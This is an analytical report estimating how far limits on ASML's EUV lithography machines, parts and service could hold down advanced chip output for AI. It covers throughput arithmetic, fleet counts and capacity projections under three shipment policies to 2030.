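# Limiting EUV machines, parts and service as a way to hold down advanced chip output

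## What EUV machines do and why only ASML sells them

Chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to print the finest patterns on their most advanced chips, with light of 13.5 nanometres wavelength (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Only ASML, of Veldhoven in the Netherlands, sells the machines. People who want to restrain the supply of computing power for artificial intelligence might therefore ask whether limits on ASML's new machines, spare parts and maintenance could hold down the world's output of advanced chips, and if so, how far and how fast.

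The Netherlands already uses ASML's position more narrowly, to block sales of EUV machines to China, as VerWey noted in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024), a history for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A worldwide limit would mainly affect Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and would come when machines are already in short supply. In October 2026 ASML announced record quarterly sales of €11.7 billion and warned that it could not keep up with demand from AI, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up with AI demand* (2026).

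### From wafer to chip

A chip starts as a small patch on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that holds many copies of the same design. The factory, or fab, builds the chips up in layers, with transistors at the bottom and wiring above. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 describes how a fab makes one layer. The fab deposits a film of material, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, and projects a pattern onto it. It then bakes and develops the resist to fix the pattern, and uses reactive gases to etch away the material the resist does not protect. For some layers, it also bombards the wafer with ions to tune the silicon's electrical properties. The fab then strips off the resist and starts the next layer. A wafer can take six months to go through the whole process.

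The pattern comes from a mask, a plate that carries the design of one layer at several times its final size. A machine called a scanner projects the pattern onto one small field of the wafer, shifts the wafer, and repeats until the wafer is full. Each pass of a wafer through an EUV scanner is called an EUV exposure, and a wafer of advanced chips needs many.

A formula called the Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature a scanner can print:

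CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the feature size and λ the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k₁ is a factor that engineers lower by refining the optics and the process. The older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography, uses 193-nanometre light and keeps a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises NA. EUV light's wavelength is about fourteen times shorter, and the water makes up only part of that difference. Standard EUV machines, with an NA of 0.33, print 13-nanometre features, which ASML's *EUV lithography systems* describes as unreachable with DUV. The newest models, called High NA, have an NA of 0.55, for which the formula predicts features of 13 × 0.33 / 0.55, or just under 8 nanometres. ASML gives the figure as 8.

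A fab without EUV can still make a fine layer with several coarser DUV exposures, a technique called multi-patterning. VerWey cites an ASML estimate that a "7-nanometre" chip takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with DUV. (Names like "7-nanometre" refer to a generation of manufacturing process, or node, and no longer give the size of any particular feature.) The extra steps use more masks and photoresist, and each can introduce a defect. EUV is much better for making such chips, but DUV can still make them, so any estimate of what limiting EUV could achieve has to account for DUV production.

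### Inside the machine

Making the light is the hard part. A generator fires droplets of molten tin, each 30 micrometres across, through a vacuum chamber at 70 metres a second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc. A second, far stronger pulse vaporises the disc into a plasma that gives off EUV light. ASML puts the plasma's temperature at about 500,000 kelvin. This happens 50,000 times a second, so the droplets are less than 1.5 millimetres apart.

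A curved mirror called the collector gathers the light and focuses it into the scanner. The collector sits close to exploding tin, so ASML shields it with a curtain of hydrogen, as the technology journalist Paul van Gerven explains. The shield is imperfect, so engineers eventually have to swap the collector for a clean one, though the sources typically run for well over a year first, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*.

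Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine uses mirrors instead of lenses and keeps the whole light path in a near-vacuum. A single surface reflects little EUV, so each mirror has many alternating layers, each a few nanometres thick, whose weak reflections reinforce one another. Even so, every mirror absorbs a good part of the light. One group of mirrors shapes the beam and directs it onto the mask, which is itself a mirror. Another group shrinks the reflected pattern and projects it onto the wafer. The wafer sits on a stage that must position it with nanometre precision while moving fast. ASML's machines have two such stages, so they can measure one wafer while exposing another, and the latest standard model processes about 220 wafers an hour.

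A finished EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and, by VerWey's count, contains 100,000 parts and two kilometres of hosing. Delivering one takes 40 containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so it would be hard to move one secretly.

### Which layers need EUV

An AI accelerator, a chip that trains and runs AI models, combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. In the processor, EUV machines print the transistors and the dense structures closest to them, which ASML calls the foundation layers. DUV machines print the coarser layers above, which are the majority. An advanced fab therefore needs both kinds of machine, and will for many years.

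HBM is a stack of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. DRAM makers adopted EUV later than processor makers and use it for fewer layers, but the number is growing. ASML attributes the growth in 2025 to a lower cost per EUV exposure. A limit on EUV would therefore affect both the processor and the memory in an accelerator, though probably the processor more.

### How ASML ended up alone

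The idea of EUV lithography came from outside ASML. Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, began working on it in 1984. When he showed a first image two years later, his audience seemed unwilling to believe it. AT&T's Bell Laboratories took a similar proposal to the US government in 1986 and got a scathing review, but American national laboratories pursued the work anyway. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, says it spent $1 billion on advanced lithography between 1991 and 2005.

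After the Department of Energy ended its funding in the mid-1990s, the chipmaker Intel led the formation of a consortium, EUV LLC, in 1997. The consortium committed $250 million to the laboratories and received the rights to what they invented. Nikon and Canon of Japan then led the world in lithography sales, but the US government would not let the consortium license its technology to Japanese suppliers. The consortium's former head later wrote that this had prevented a robust competitive market in EUV. ASML joined the consortium in 1999, over objections from some American officials. In exchange, it promised to build a factory in the United States, buy 55 percent of the components in its future EUV machines from American suppliers, and share the results of EUCLIDES, the European research programme that it led with the German optics firm Zeiss. The promise about components is one reason the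 US government now claims a say over the machines. In 2001 ASML bought the last American maker of lithography machines.

That ban does not fully explain the monopoly. Japan had its own publicly funded EUV programmes, and by VerWey's account Canon spent years on X-rays and Nikon on electron beams, rival techniques that never reached production. EUV was not an obvious choice either. In 1997 an American industry task force ranked it fourth among the candidates to succeed DUV. ASML had hoped to deliver its first machines to Intel in 2005, according to the Fortune article *'Gone too far'* (Hetzner, 2021). That year a conference speaker was still predicting that "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV."

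The cost of EUV's long development eventually drove out ASML's competitors. In 2001 ASML and Nikon were quoting $15 million to $20 million a machine; by 2010 ASML's first pre-production system cost $120 million. Canon gave up by 2009 and Nikon in 2011. ASML was also short of cash, but its customers rescued it in 2012. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC $1 billion each, to research and rollout in exchange for shares. ASML then offered $2.5 billion for Cymer, a San Diego developer of light sources, to fix the component that was delaying EUV. Products containing EUV-made chips finally reached the market in 2019. By ASML's count, it had spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years.

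A newcomer would have to repeat most of this for a market of a few dozen machines a year, while competing with ASML, which now spends €4.7 billion a year on research across all its products. In its report for 2025, ASML still described itself as the world's only manufacturer of EUV systems. Hetzner had predicted in 2021 that the virtual monopoly would last until 2025, when rivals would presumably catch up. Nikon and Canon compete with ASML only in DUV, and the rival technologies in development have not yet led to a second seller.

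### Suppliers, buyers and prices

ASML is mainly a designer and assembler. It buys in about 80 percent of its materials and components by value, and for EUV machines it often has one source for a part, because the parts are too specialised for a second supplier to pay. Three of these sources would be especially hard to replace:

- Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany is the sole supplier of the optics, under an exclusive arrangement. Its capacity caps the number of machines ASML can build. If Zeiss stopped for long, ASML says, it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business".
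- TRUMPF, also German, makes the high-power laser that strikes the tin, as it describes in TRUMPF's *What EUV lithography is*.
- Cymer, which ASML now owns, develops the light source in San Diego.

Like the Dutch government, the German and US governments can stop production of EUV machines, because their countries each host a supplier that ASML cannot do without. Japan can instead limit the use of finished machines, because its firms AGC and Hoya make the blank plates for EUV masks, and a scanner cannot print chip patterns without a mask.

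EUV machines also have few buyers. TSMC, Samsung and Intel use them to make processors, and Samsung, SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States use them to make memory. Two customers, which ASML does not name, accounted for 38 percent of its total sales in 2025. Chinese customers, who could not buy EUV machines, accounted for another 29 percent, so a large part of ASML's business lies outside EUV.

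Early EUV models sold for roughly €100 million to €120 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC*, and prices have risen with each generation.

| Model | NA | Chips it serves | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400C and NXE:3600D | 0.33 | 7, 5 and 3 nm processors; DRAM (3600D) | €140–170 million |
| NXE:3800E | 0.33 | 2 nm processors; newest DRAM | about €230 million (estimate) |
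| EXE series (High NA) | 0.55 | Processors at 2 nm and below; newest DRAM | over €350 million |

The price estimate for the NXE:3800E comes from ASML's sales. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* gives 2025 sales of €11.6 billion for 48 EUV machines, an average of about €240 million each. Four of those were High NA models. If they sold for €350 million each, the other 44 averaged about €230 million. I expect nearly all of those 44 were NXE:3800Es, the current model.

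High NA machines still matter little for total output. Lapedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* reports that Intel is the first company to ship processors made with them in high volume. Samsung and TSMC plan to adopt them over the next several years, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML's $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026).

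### Three levers

ASML sells chipmakers new machines, parts and upgrades for the machines they already have, and its engineers' labour. A government could restrict any one of these alone, and the effects would differ a good deal depending on which it chose.

ASML recorded sales of 44 EUV systems in 2024 and 48 in 2025. Withholding new machines would limit growth in advanced chip output, but fabs would keep printing chips with the machines they already own.

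Withholding parts and upgrades would affect the installed base, the machines already delivered and in use. Spare parts such as collectors keep a scanner at its present output, so a fab that ran out of them would lose production over time. Upgrades raise output. The NXE:3800E handles 37 percent more wafers an hour than the model before it, and in 2025 ASML finished bringing machines already in customers' fabs up to its full specification. These upgrades shifted a substantial portion of ASML's EUV revenue from machine sales to the installed base. A ban on new machines that didn't cover upgrades would therefore still let chipmakers increase output.

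Withholding service would take away the people who maintain, repair and adjust the scanners. ASML has around 10,000 customer support employees, who work around the clock. Service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales. The effect of withdrawing these employees is harder to predict than the effect of ending sales, because it depends on how much of their work others can do. ASML lists as a business risk that customers may do more of the servicing themselves or find third parties to do it.

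## How many chips an EUV machine makes possible

What a government would gain by withholding an EUV machine, or by letting one fall idle, depends on how many chips that machine makes possible. The arithmetic is short:

finished wafers a year = machines × wafers per hour × 8,760 × productive share ÷ EUV exposures per wafer

A year has 8,760 hours. A scanner's productive share is the fraction of those hours it spends exposing wafers that will become products. This is lower than its availability, the fraction of hours it is able to run, because a working scanner is sometimes idle for lack of wafers or in use for tests.

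If one NXE:3800E runs at its rated 220 wafers an hour and is productive for 75 percent of the year, it makes 220 × 8,760 × 0.75 exposures, or about 1.45 million. In a fab whose wafers need 20 EUV exposures each, that is enough for about 72,000 finished wafers a year. A real fab has many scanners, and it can give each layer its own scanner or put every scanner on one layer at a time. *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026* (Chen, 2026) shows that the output per machine is the same either way.

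The figure of 72,000 is almost certainly too high, probably by a factor of two or more, and the main reason is speed.

### Why scanners run slower than their rating

ASML's rated speeds assume a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, a wafer with 96 full fields and, for the NXE:3800E, a clean collector mirror, according to *EUV Industrialization*, a set of ASML conference slides (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023). The dose is the energy the light delivers to each unit area of photoresist. The source's power is fixed, so the scanner has to sweep each field more slowly when a layer needs a higher dose.

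Fine layers often need a higher dose because EUV light has fewer, more energetic photons. Each carries about fourteen times the energy of a 193-nanometre DUV photon, so the same dose contains only a fourteenth as many. Photons land at random, so the number hitting a very small feature can vary enough to break a line or close up a hole. A higher dose reduces this variation relative to the total, and finer features need it more.

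At 220 wafers an hour, a machine spends 16.4 seconds on each wafer, partly on exposure and partly on moving and swapping wafers. Roughly, doubling the dose would halve the speed to 110 wafers an hour if exposure took all of that time, or cut it to about 147 if exposure took half.

ASML's production totals imply a much lower average. By Maas and colleagues' count, fabs had exposed 59 million wafers on EUV machines by the end of 2021 and 111 million a year later, counting a wafer again each time it passed through a machine. Over the same year, the total number of machines shipped rose from 127 to 181. An average of about 154 machines therefore made 52 million exposures in 2022, or roughly 340,000 each. That is 39 an hour over the whole year, while the newest model was rated at 160 an hour.

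The hardware could run much faster than the fleet did. In 2022, 51 machines each exposed more than half a million wafers, which is at least 57 an hour around the clock, and one averaged more than 2,900 a day for a week, or 121 an hour. Part of the gap arose because some machines in the count had only just shipped and were still being installed, and because older models were rated at 112 or 135 wafers an hour. High doses, downtime and idle time must account for the rest, though the share due to each can't be worked out from the totals.

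Two estimates from 2026 also fall well below the rating. In a podcast interview in March, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put real speed at about 75 wafers an hour and uptime at 90 percent, which makes about 590,000 exposures a year. Chen worked backwards from an order that SK Hynix disclosed the same month, worth almost 12 trillion won (about $8 billion) and enough to buy about 40 machines. He assumed that half of them would be used for a planned 100,000 wafers a month of new DRAM with five EUV layers. Each machine would then need to process only 833 wafers a day, or 43 an hour at 80 percent uptime. Chen argues that if the machines could process 58 an hour, 15 would have been enough for the new DRAM.

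I put little weight on Chen's number because the half-and-half split is a guess, and a chipmaker short of machines has good reason to order more than it immediately needs. Patel's figure is more useful, though he didn't explain how he derived it. The 2022 average comes from actual counts but is old, and fabs have since added faster machines. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told shareholders that customers' EUV wafer capacity had grown by more than 30 percent in twelve months, according to MarketBeat's *ASML AGM* (2026). A range of 340,000 to 590,000 exposures per machine per year seems fair for today's fleet, and a busy fab with new machines is more likely to be in the upper half.

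### Exposures per wafer

The divisor in the formula is better documented. Dassen (2024), in *Business model and capital allocation strategy*, gave investors ASML's averages for advanced logic (the industry's word for processors) and for DRAM. Dassen is ASML's chief financial officer. His figures agree well with reports about individual processes:

| Process | EUV exposures or layers per wafer | Source |
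|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic, average in 2025 | 19–21 | Dassen |
| 3 nm logic | about 20 | Patel; TrendForce (for Samsung) |
| 2 nm logic, Samsung | high 20s | TrendForce |
| 1.4 nm logic, Samsung | over 30 | TrendForce |
| Advanced logic, average in 2030 | 25–30 | Dassen |
| DRAM, average in 2025 | 5 | Dassen |
| DRAM, average in 2030 | 7–10 | Dassen |

TrendForce, a market research firm, counts layers, each of which needs at least one exposure. Patel counts about 70 lithography layers in total on a 3-nanometre wafer, so EUV prints fewer than a third of them.

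The memory process that matters most for AI is 1c, the sixth generation of "10-nanometre" DRAM. TrendForce also reported that Samsung planned more than five EUV layers for 1c and meant to use it in HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix has since moved to six layers, according to Wccftech's *SK hynix reportedly ramps 1c DRAM to six EUV layers*.

ASML counts one High NA exposure as two standard ones in its averages, because a High NA machine can print in one pass some layers that would otherwise take two. The latest High NA model reached 135 wafers an hour in acceptance tests, according to *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026). On layers that would otherwise take two passes, it would match a standard machine running at 270 wafers an hour. Its availability was still only 84 percent in July 2026, and ASML had shipped just eight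 High NA systems by the end of 2025.

Every term in the formula multiplies or divides, so a 10 percent gain in speed or uptime gives 10 percent more wafers. The table shows how much the result for one machine varies.

| Case | Wafers per hour | Productive share | Exposures per wafer | Finished wafers a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 220 | 75% | 20 | 72,000 |
| Uptime nearly all productive | 220 | 90% | 20 | 87,000 |
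| 2 nm wafers | 220 | 75% | 28 | 52,000 |
| Double dose, exposure half of wafer time | 147 | 75% | 20 | 48,000 |
| Double dose, exposure all of wafer time | 110 | 75% | 20 | 36,000 |
| Patel's speed and uptime | 75 | 90% | 20 | 30,000 |
| Average machine in 2022 | 39 | whole year | 20 | 17,000 |

When EUV machines limit a fab's output, moving from 3-nanometre to 2-nanometre production cuts the number of wafers it can make by more than a quarter. The loss of computing power is smaller because each 2-nanometre wafer holds more transistors.

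### From wafers to gigawatts

The largest AI processors come close to filling the scanner's field, which is 26 by 33 millimetres. If a processor die measures 800 square millimetres, a standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 64, after losses around the edge. If 70 percent work, the wafer yields 45 good dies, enough for about 22 accelerators that use two dies each, as Nvidia's recent ones do. At Patel's speed, a single EUV machine could print the processors for about 650,000 such accelerators a year, or about 470,000 if only half the dies worked.

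Those accelerators also need memory, which requires EUV exposures too, and Patel's estimate covers both logic and memory. He counts 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 of DRAM for a gigawatt of data centre filled with Nvidia's Rubin chips. The 3-nanometre wafers take 20 exposures each, or 1.1 million in total. Patel gives only a total of about 2 million for all the wafers, but ASML's average of five exposures per DRAM wafer accounts for another 850,000, and the 5-nanometre wafers add at most 120,000. At 590,000 exposures per machine, 2 million exposures require 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds up to three and a half.

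Three and a half EUV machines can supply the chips for a new gigawatt of data center capacity every year for as long as the machines last. Patel estimates that together they cost about $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for each gigawatt.

Patel's estimate of 55,000 3-nanometre wafers per gigawatt looks high if it covers only accelerators. At 22 accelerators per wafer, that would make 1.2 million, leaving about 800 watts for each, which is less than a current two-die accelerator draws on its own. If each took 2 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, a gigawatt would support 500,000 accelerators and need only about 23,000 wafers. Part of the difference must be the central processors and networking chips that go with the accelerators, since Patel says most of the Rubin family will use the 3-nanometre process. Poor early yields could explain more of it. If 23,000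 wafers were enough, a gigawatt would need about 1.4 million exposures, mostly for memory, or 2.4 machines at the speed Patel assumes.

Machine speed affects this estimate even more. Using Patel's figure of 2 million exposures, a gigawatt needs 1.4 machines at the worked example's pace but nearly six at the 2022 average. Three and a half machines per gigawatt is a reasonable middle figure, and I think anything from two to six is possible.

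### How many machines there are, and where

Maas and colleagues count 181 production EUV machines that ASML had shipped by the end of 2022, excluding the earlier development models. ASML shipped nine more in the first quarter of 2023. If it shipped between 36 machines in 2023 (the first-quarter pace) and 54 (the 2022 total), the total at the end of 2023 was between 217 and 235. Adding the 44 systems ASML sold in 2024 and the 48 in 2025 gives between 309 and 327 at the end of 2025. (ASML counts sales when it books the revenue, which can be some months after shipping.) ASML planned for at least 60 standard machines in 2026, so the total should reach 370 to 390 by the end of that year. Few will have been retired, since about 95 percent of all the systems ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

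Some sources also give a figure of about 280. That is roughly right for the end of 2024, for which the same calculation gives 261 to 279, but it is now about 100 too low. Patel's March 2026 range of 250 to 300 was also a little low.

TSMC's share of the world's EUV machines rose from 42 percent in 2019 to 50 percent in 2020 and 56 percent by 2024, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* (2024). Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools* equates the 56 percent to 130 machines, which implies a world total of 232. Tom's Hardware dates that count to mid-2024, but TSMC's own statement, as DIGITIMES (2024) reported it, ties the growth to the end of 2023, and a world total of 232 fits the shipment figures for that date well.

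Tom's Hardware also suggests that TSMC has since reached about 200 EUV machines. That seems too high, because TSMC would have had to take about 70 of the 92 machines sold in 2024 and 2025, while Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Intel were also buying. If TSMC had kept its 56 percent share, it would have had about 180 at the end of 2025.

I know of no public count of EUV machines by country, but Taiwan probably holds about half of the world's total, because most of TSMC's machines are there and Micron has an EUV site there too. South Korea comes second, with Samsung and SK Hynix. Most of the others are in the United States, with smaller numbers elsewhere. ASML's 2023 map of existing and planned EUV sites shows Intel in Oregon, Arizona, Ireland and Israel, Micron in Idaho, and the newcomer Rapidus in Japan.

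ASML's sales are shifting towards South Korea, which took 45 percent of its machine sales in the first quarter of 2026, against 23 percent for Taiwan and 12 percent for the United States, according to Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time*. Those shares include DUV machines, but EUV made up two-thirds of the quarter's system sales. Memory makers accounted for the larger part of the quarter's system sales, as heise online's *Lithography systems* also reported.

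The models' introduction dates give a rough breakdown of the machines by type. Just over 100 machines shipped before the middle of 2021, nearly all of them NXE:3400B and 3400C models. Most shipments from then until 2024 were of the NXE:3600D, which is probably the most common type, with between 110 and 150 in use. The NXE:3800E accounts for most of the rest and for nearly all current deliveries. Because the NXE:3800E is faster than the earlier models, stopping service to the oldest third of the machines would cut output by less than a third.

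### How much of the capacity serves AI

Chipmakers don't publish AI's share of EUV exposures, but Patel's numbers allow an estimate. He expects about 20 gigawatts of new data centre capacity to open in the United States in 2026, according to Kandek's summary of the interview, *Dylan Patel from SemiAnalysis at Dwarkesh* (2026). At 2 million exposures per gigawatt, that capacity takes 40 million exposures. The world has had an average of about 345 EUV machines this year. At Patel's speed they could make about 204 million exposures, of which AI would use 20 percent. At the 2022 pace they could make about 117 million, and AI's share would be 34 percent.

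Both figures leave out data centres in the rest of the world, which makes them too low. But many of the accelerators going into service this year use an older 4-nanometre process with fewer EUV layers, and some of the new capacity will not hold accelerators at all, both of which make the figures too high. A figure between a quarter and two-fifths seems likely to me, but there is little evidence.

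The remainder can only be split roughly. Tom's Hardware reports that logic makers accounted for 66 percent of ASML's system sales in 2025 and memory makers for 34 percent. If EUV exposures divide the same way, about half of them go to processors for phones, personal computers and ordinary servers, and a fifth to a quarter go to ordinary memory.

AI's share is rising quickly. Patel says Apple took the vast majority of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2025. Nvidia alone will have more than 70 percent of that output by 2027, according to figures his interviewer attributed to SemiAnalysis. In 2024 Dassen forecast slower growth, with servers, data centres and storage rising from 23 percent of all chip sales by value in 2025 to 34 percent in 2030, but the AI boom has since exceeded that forecast.

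The effect of a worldwide limit depends on how much of the EUV capacity AI already uses. If AI used a third of EUV exposures and a government froze the total, AI chip output could still triple by taking over every other user's share. AI buyers would outbid most of the other users, because scanners account for a small part of a data centre's cost. A limit on EUV would therefore raise the price of phones and computers well before it stopped the growth of AI.

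Patel thinks this kind of shift is nearly over, and that phone and computer makers have little capacity left to give up. He may be right about the next year or two, because long-term contracts tie up much of the supply and TSMC prefers to serve steady markets first. Patel says, for example, that TSMC is keener to make Amazon's central processors than its AI chips. But on the estimate above, well over half of EUV exposures still go to something other than AI, and a high enough price could move more of that capacity to AI despite the contracts and TSMC's caution.

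### When something else runs out first

The formula gives the maximum output that EUV allows. Actual output is lower when another input runs out first, which has usually happened in recent years. A couple of years ago the shortage was in advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory in one accelerator. In 2025 it was in electrical power. By March 2026, according to Patel, the shortage had moved to the chips themselves, with too little memory, too few TSMC logic wafers and too few fabs to make them.

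The order in which inputs limit AI computing depends on how long each takes to expand. Packaging is much simpler than chipmaking. A data centre takes less than a year to build, and Amazon has finished some in eight months. A fab takes two to three years, so a shortage of cleanroom, the dust-free space where the machines stand, lasts longer. Production of EUV machines takes even longer to expand because ASML's suppliers have to grow first. Patel therefore expects ASML to become the main limit on AI computing in 2028 or 2029.

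There are signs that it could come sooner. Lapedus quotes an estimate by the TD Cowen analyst Krish Sankar that TSMC wants about 45 EUV machines in 2027 but may get 38 of the 88 that ASML delivers. Chipmakers are also trying to get more out of the machines they have. In the *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Dassen said that ASML's third-quarter revenue from service and upgrades was €400 million above its forecast, mainly because customers wanted upgrades.

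Even in 2030, the supply of EUV machines would not tightly limit AI chip output. Patel expects about 700 machines by then, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked of adding a gigawatt a week, which would use about a quarter of that capacity. Patel also leaves out gains in machine speed, and ASML is aiming for about 330 wafers an hour by 2031, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

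How much chip output is lost with a machine therefore depends on where it is used and what is scarce at the time. If a fab is waiting for cleanroom space or has spare scanner time, losing one scanner may not reduce its output at first. If memory is the scarcest part of an accelerator, losing a scanner from a DRAM line reduces the number of finished accelerators, while losing one from a processor line may only shrink a surplus of processors. Once EUV itself is the limit, each lost machine reduces output by its full capacity, which at Patel's rates is about 590,000 exposures a year, or the chips for roughly 0.3 gigawatts of AI data centre.

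## What stopping or capping new machines would do

The world's EUV capacity changes from year to year like this:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity − retirements + field upgrades + new machines

A halt on shipments would only stop new machines from being added. Almost no machines are being retired, so the roughly 385 in use at the end of 2026 would keep capacity about level, or let it rise slowly as ASML upgraded them. The effect of a halt would depend on how fast capacity would otherwise have grown.

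### ASML's expansion plans

ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025 and at first planned to ship at least 60 low-NA ones in 2026. By July, ASML (2026) had raised that to about 65 and planned 30 percent more for 2027, or about 85. It was also investigating a further 30 percent for 2028, which would mean about 110. According to a bilingual transcript of the July earnings call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), orders already covered nearly all of the 2027 output. ASML did not yet have orders for 110 machines in 2028, but it was preparing to build that many because customers' forecasts were strong.

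The machines are also getting faster. Dassen said on the July call that 30 percent more units in 2027 would add about 45 percent more wafer capacity than the 2026 shipments do. The 2026 shipments include some of the older NXE:3600D, which ASML will almost stop building this year. In 2027 nearly all will be NXE:3800Es, with a few of a new model, the NXE:3800F. Dividing 1.45 by 1.30 shows that the average machine shipped in 2027 will have about 12 percent more capacity than the average one shipped in 2026. (The 45 percent is growth in what ASML adds each year. The world's total capacity grows more slowly.)

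By October these plans were too small. Fouquet said that ASML's planned supply for 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers" (Ingham, 2026, *Europe's most valuable company says it cannot build chip kit fast enough*). Some customers wanted to place orders for 2029 and even 2030. ASML is looking for ways to build more than 110 machines in 2028. A new campus will not help until after that year, so ASML has to find room in its present buildings by shortening assembly times and moving prototypes out of production space.

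Demand exceeds supply, so any cap below ASML's plan would have an immediate effect. But Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, points out that interest in a future order does not guarantee a sale, and that customers can revise their forecasts before the machines arrive. If the AI boom ended, a cap of 65 machines a year might have no effect.

### Three paths to 2030

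A simple model can compare three policies that start in January 2027: no limit, shipments frozen at 65 low-NA machines a year, and no shipments.

The model measures capacity by adding up the machines' rated speeds. At the end of 2026 the fleet will have roughly 105 machines rated at about 125 wafers an hour, 140 at 160 and 140 at 220, for a total of about 66,000 wafers an hour. Real output is much lower, but the comparison between the paths still holds if old and new machines fall short of their ratings by similar proportions. New machines average 230 wafers an hour in 2027, 245 in 2028 and 260 after that, as the NXE:3800F replaces the NXE:3800E. With no limit, ASML ships 85 machines in 2027 and 110 a year from 2028 to 2030. The model keeps shipments flat after 2028 because ASML has published no plan beyond that year. It leaves out new High NA machines, of which ASML expects to ship only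 four or five in 2026. It also assumes that no machines are retired and that ASML continues to service all of them.

Upgrades are harder to estimate. The 48 machines sold in 2025 would have raised the fleet's total rated speed by about 25 percent. Fouquet reported growth of over 30 percent, so upgrades and better use of existing machines probably supplied at least five percentage points. The model therefore adds 5 percent a year to installed capacity.

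| Path | Machines added, 2027–2030 | Machines at end of 2030 | Capacity, end of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 415 | 800 | 135 | 180 | 235 | 290 |
| Frozen at 65 a year | 260 | 645 | 130 | 160 | 190 | 225 |
| No shipments | 0 | 385 | 105 | 110 | 115 | 120 |

(Capacity at the end of 2026 = 100.)

Compared with no limit, a freeze lowers capacity by only about 5 percent after one year and by just over a fifth at the end of 2030. A complete halt lowers it by just over a fifth after one year and by nearly three-fifths at the end of 2030. If the government also banned upgrades, the bottom row would stay at 100.

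The top row could easily be wrong. If ASML kept raising its output by 30 percent a year until 2030, capacity would reach about 330 instead of 290. But the table's figure of 800 machines is already higher than the 700 that Patel forecast in March, before ASML announced its expansion for 2027 and 2028.

The effect on AI would come later than the table suggests, because AI chipmakers could first take over capacity from other users. Suppose AI uses a third of the world's EUV capacity at the end of 2026 and its needs double every year. It would need all of the world's EUV capacity by about September 2028 under a halt, by spring 2029 under a freeze, and by about September 2029 with no limit. A halt would therefore bring the shortage forward by only a year. After that, the difference would widen quickly, because AI chip output could grow only as fast as EUV capacity, which would grow by about 5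 percent a year under a halt and nearly 25 percent with no limit. In practice, rising prices would slow AI's growth before it took all the capacity used for phone and laptop chips.

The effects of a temporary halt would outlast it, because ASML's suppliers plan their output around its forecasts. In 2025 ASML told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer DUV immersion machines than customers turned out to want. As a result, deliveries of those machines were weak in the first half of 2026, and ASML was still catching up in the second half. If a one-year pause in 2027 pushed ASML's whole EUV expansion back by a year, the world would have 690 machines at the end of 2030 instead of 800, and about 15 percent less capacity.

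### The delay before chip supply changes

The table counts each machine from the end of the year in which ASML ships it, which is too early. A chipmaker has to install the machine and get the rest of the production line working before it can sell the chips. Terafab, a chip venture of Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX, is an extreme case of this delay. Its first EUV machine is due in mid-2027, but the shell of its development fab will not be finished until late that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV tool from ASML*. SemiAnalysis expects equipment installation to take about six months after that.

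An established fab with a cleanroom ready would be quicker, but even if it brought a scanner into production in six months, its wafers could take another six months to finish. A machine shipped in January would then start adding to chip supply around the following January. A halt starting in January 2027 would hardly change chip supply that year, and supply would still grow as machines shipped in late 2026 came into use. If half of this year's 65 machines ship after June, those alone will make up more than 8 percent of the fleet.

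Some machines already delivered, most clearly the High NA ones, have also done little production work so far. Intel has run a million wafers through its High NA machines, about three-quarters of all the High NA wafers ever exposed, according to Amir's *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers* (2026). All the other owners together have exposed about 330,000, roughly as many as one average low-NA machine exposed in 2022. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to use High NA to mass-produce DRAM from 2028, and TSMC plans to use it in volume from 2030, according to TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026). Under a halt, all three could try to start earlier.

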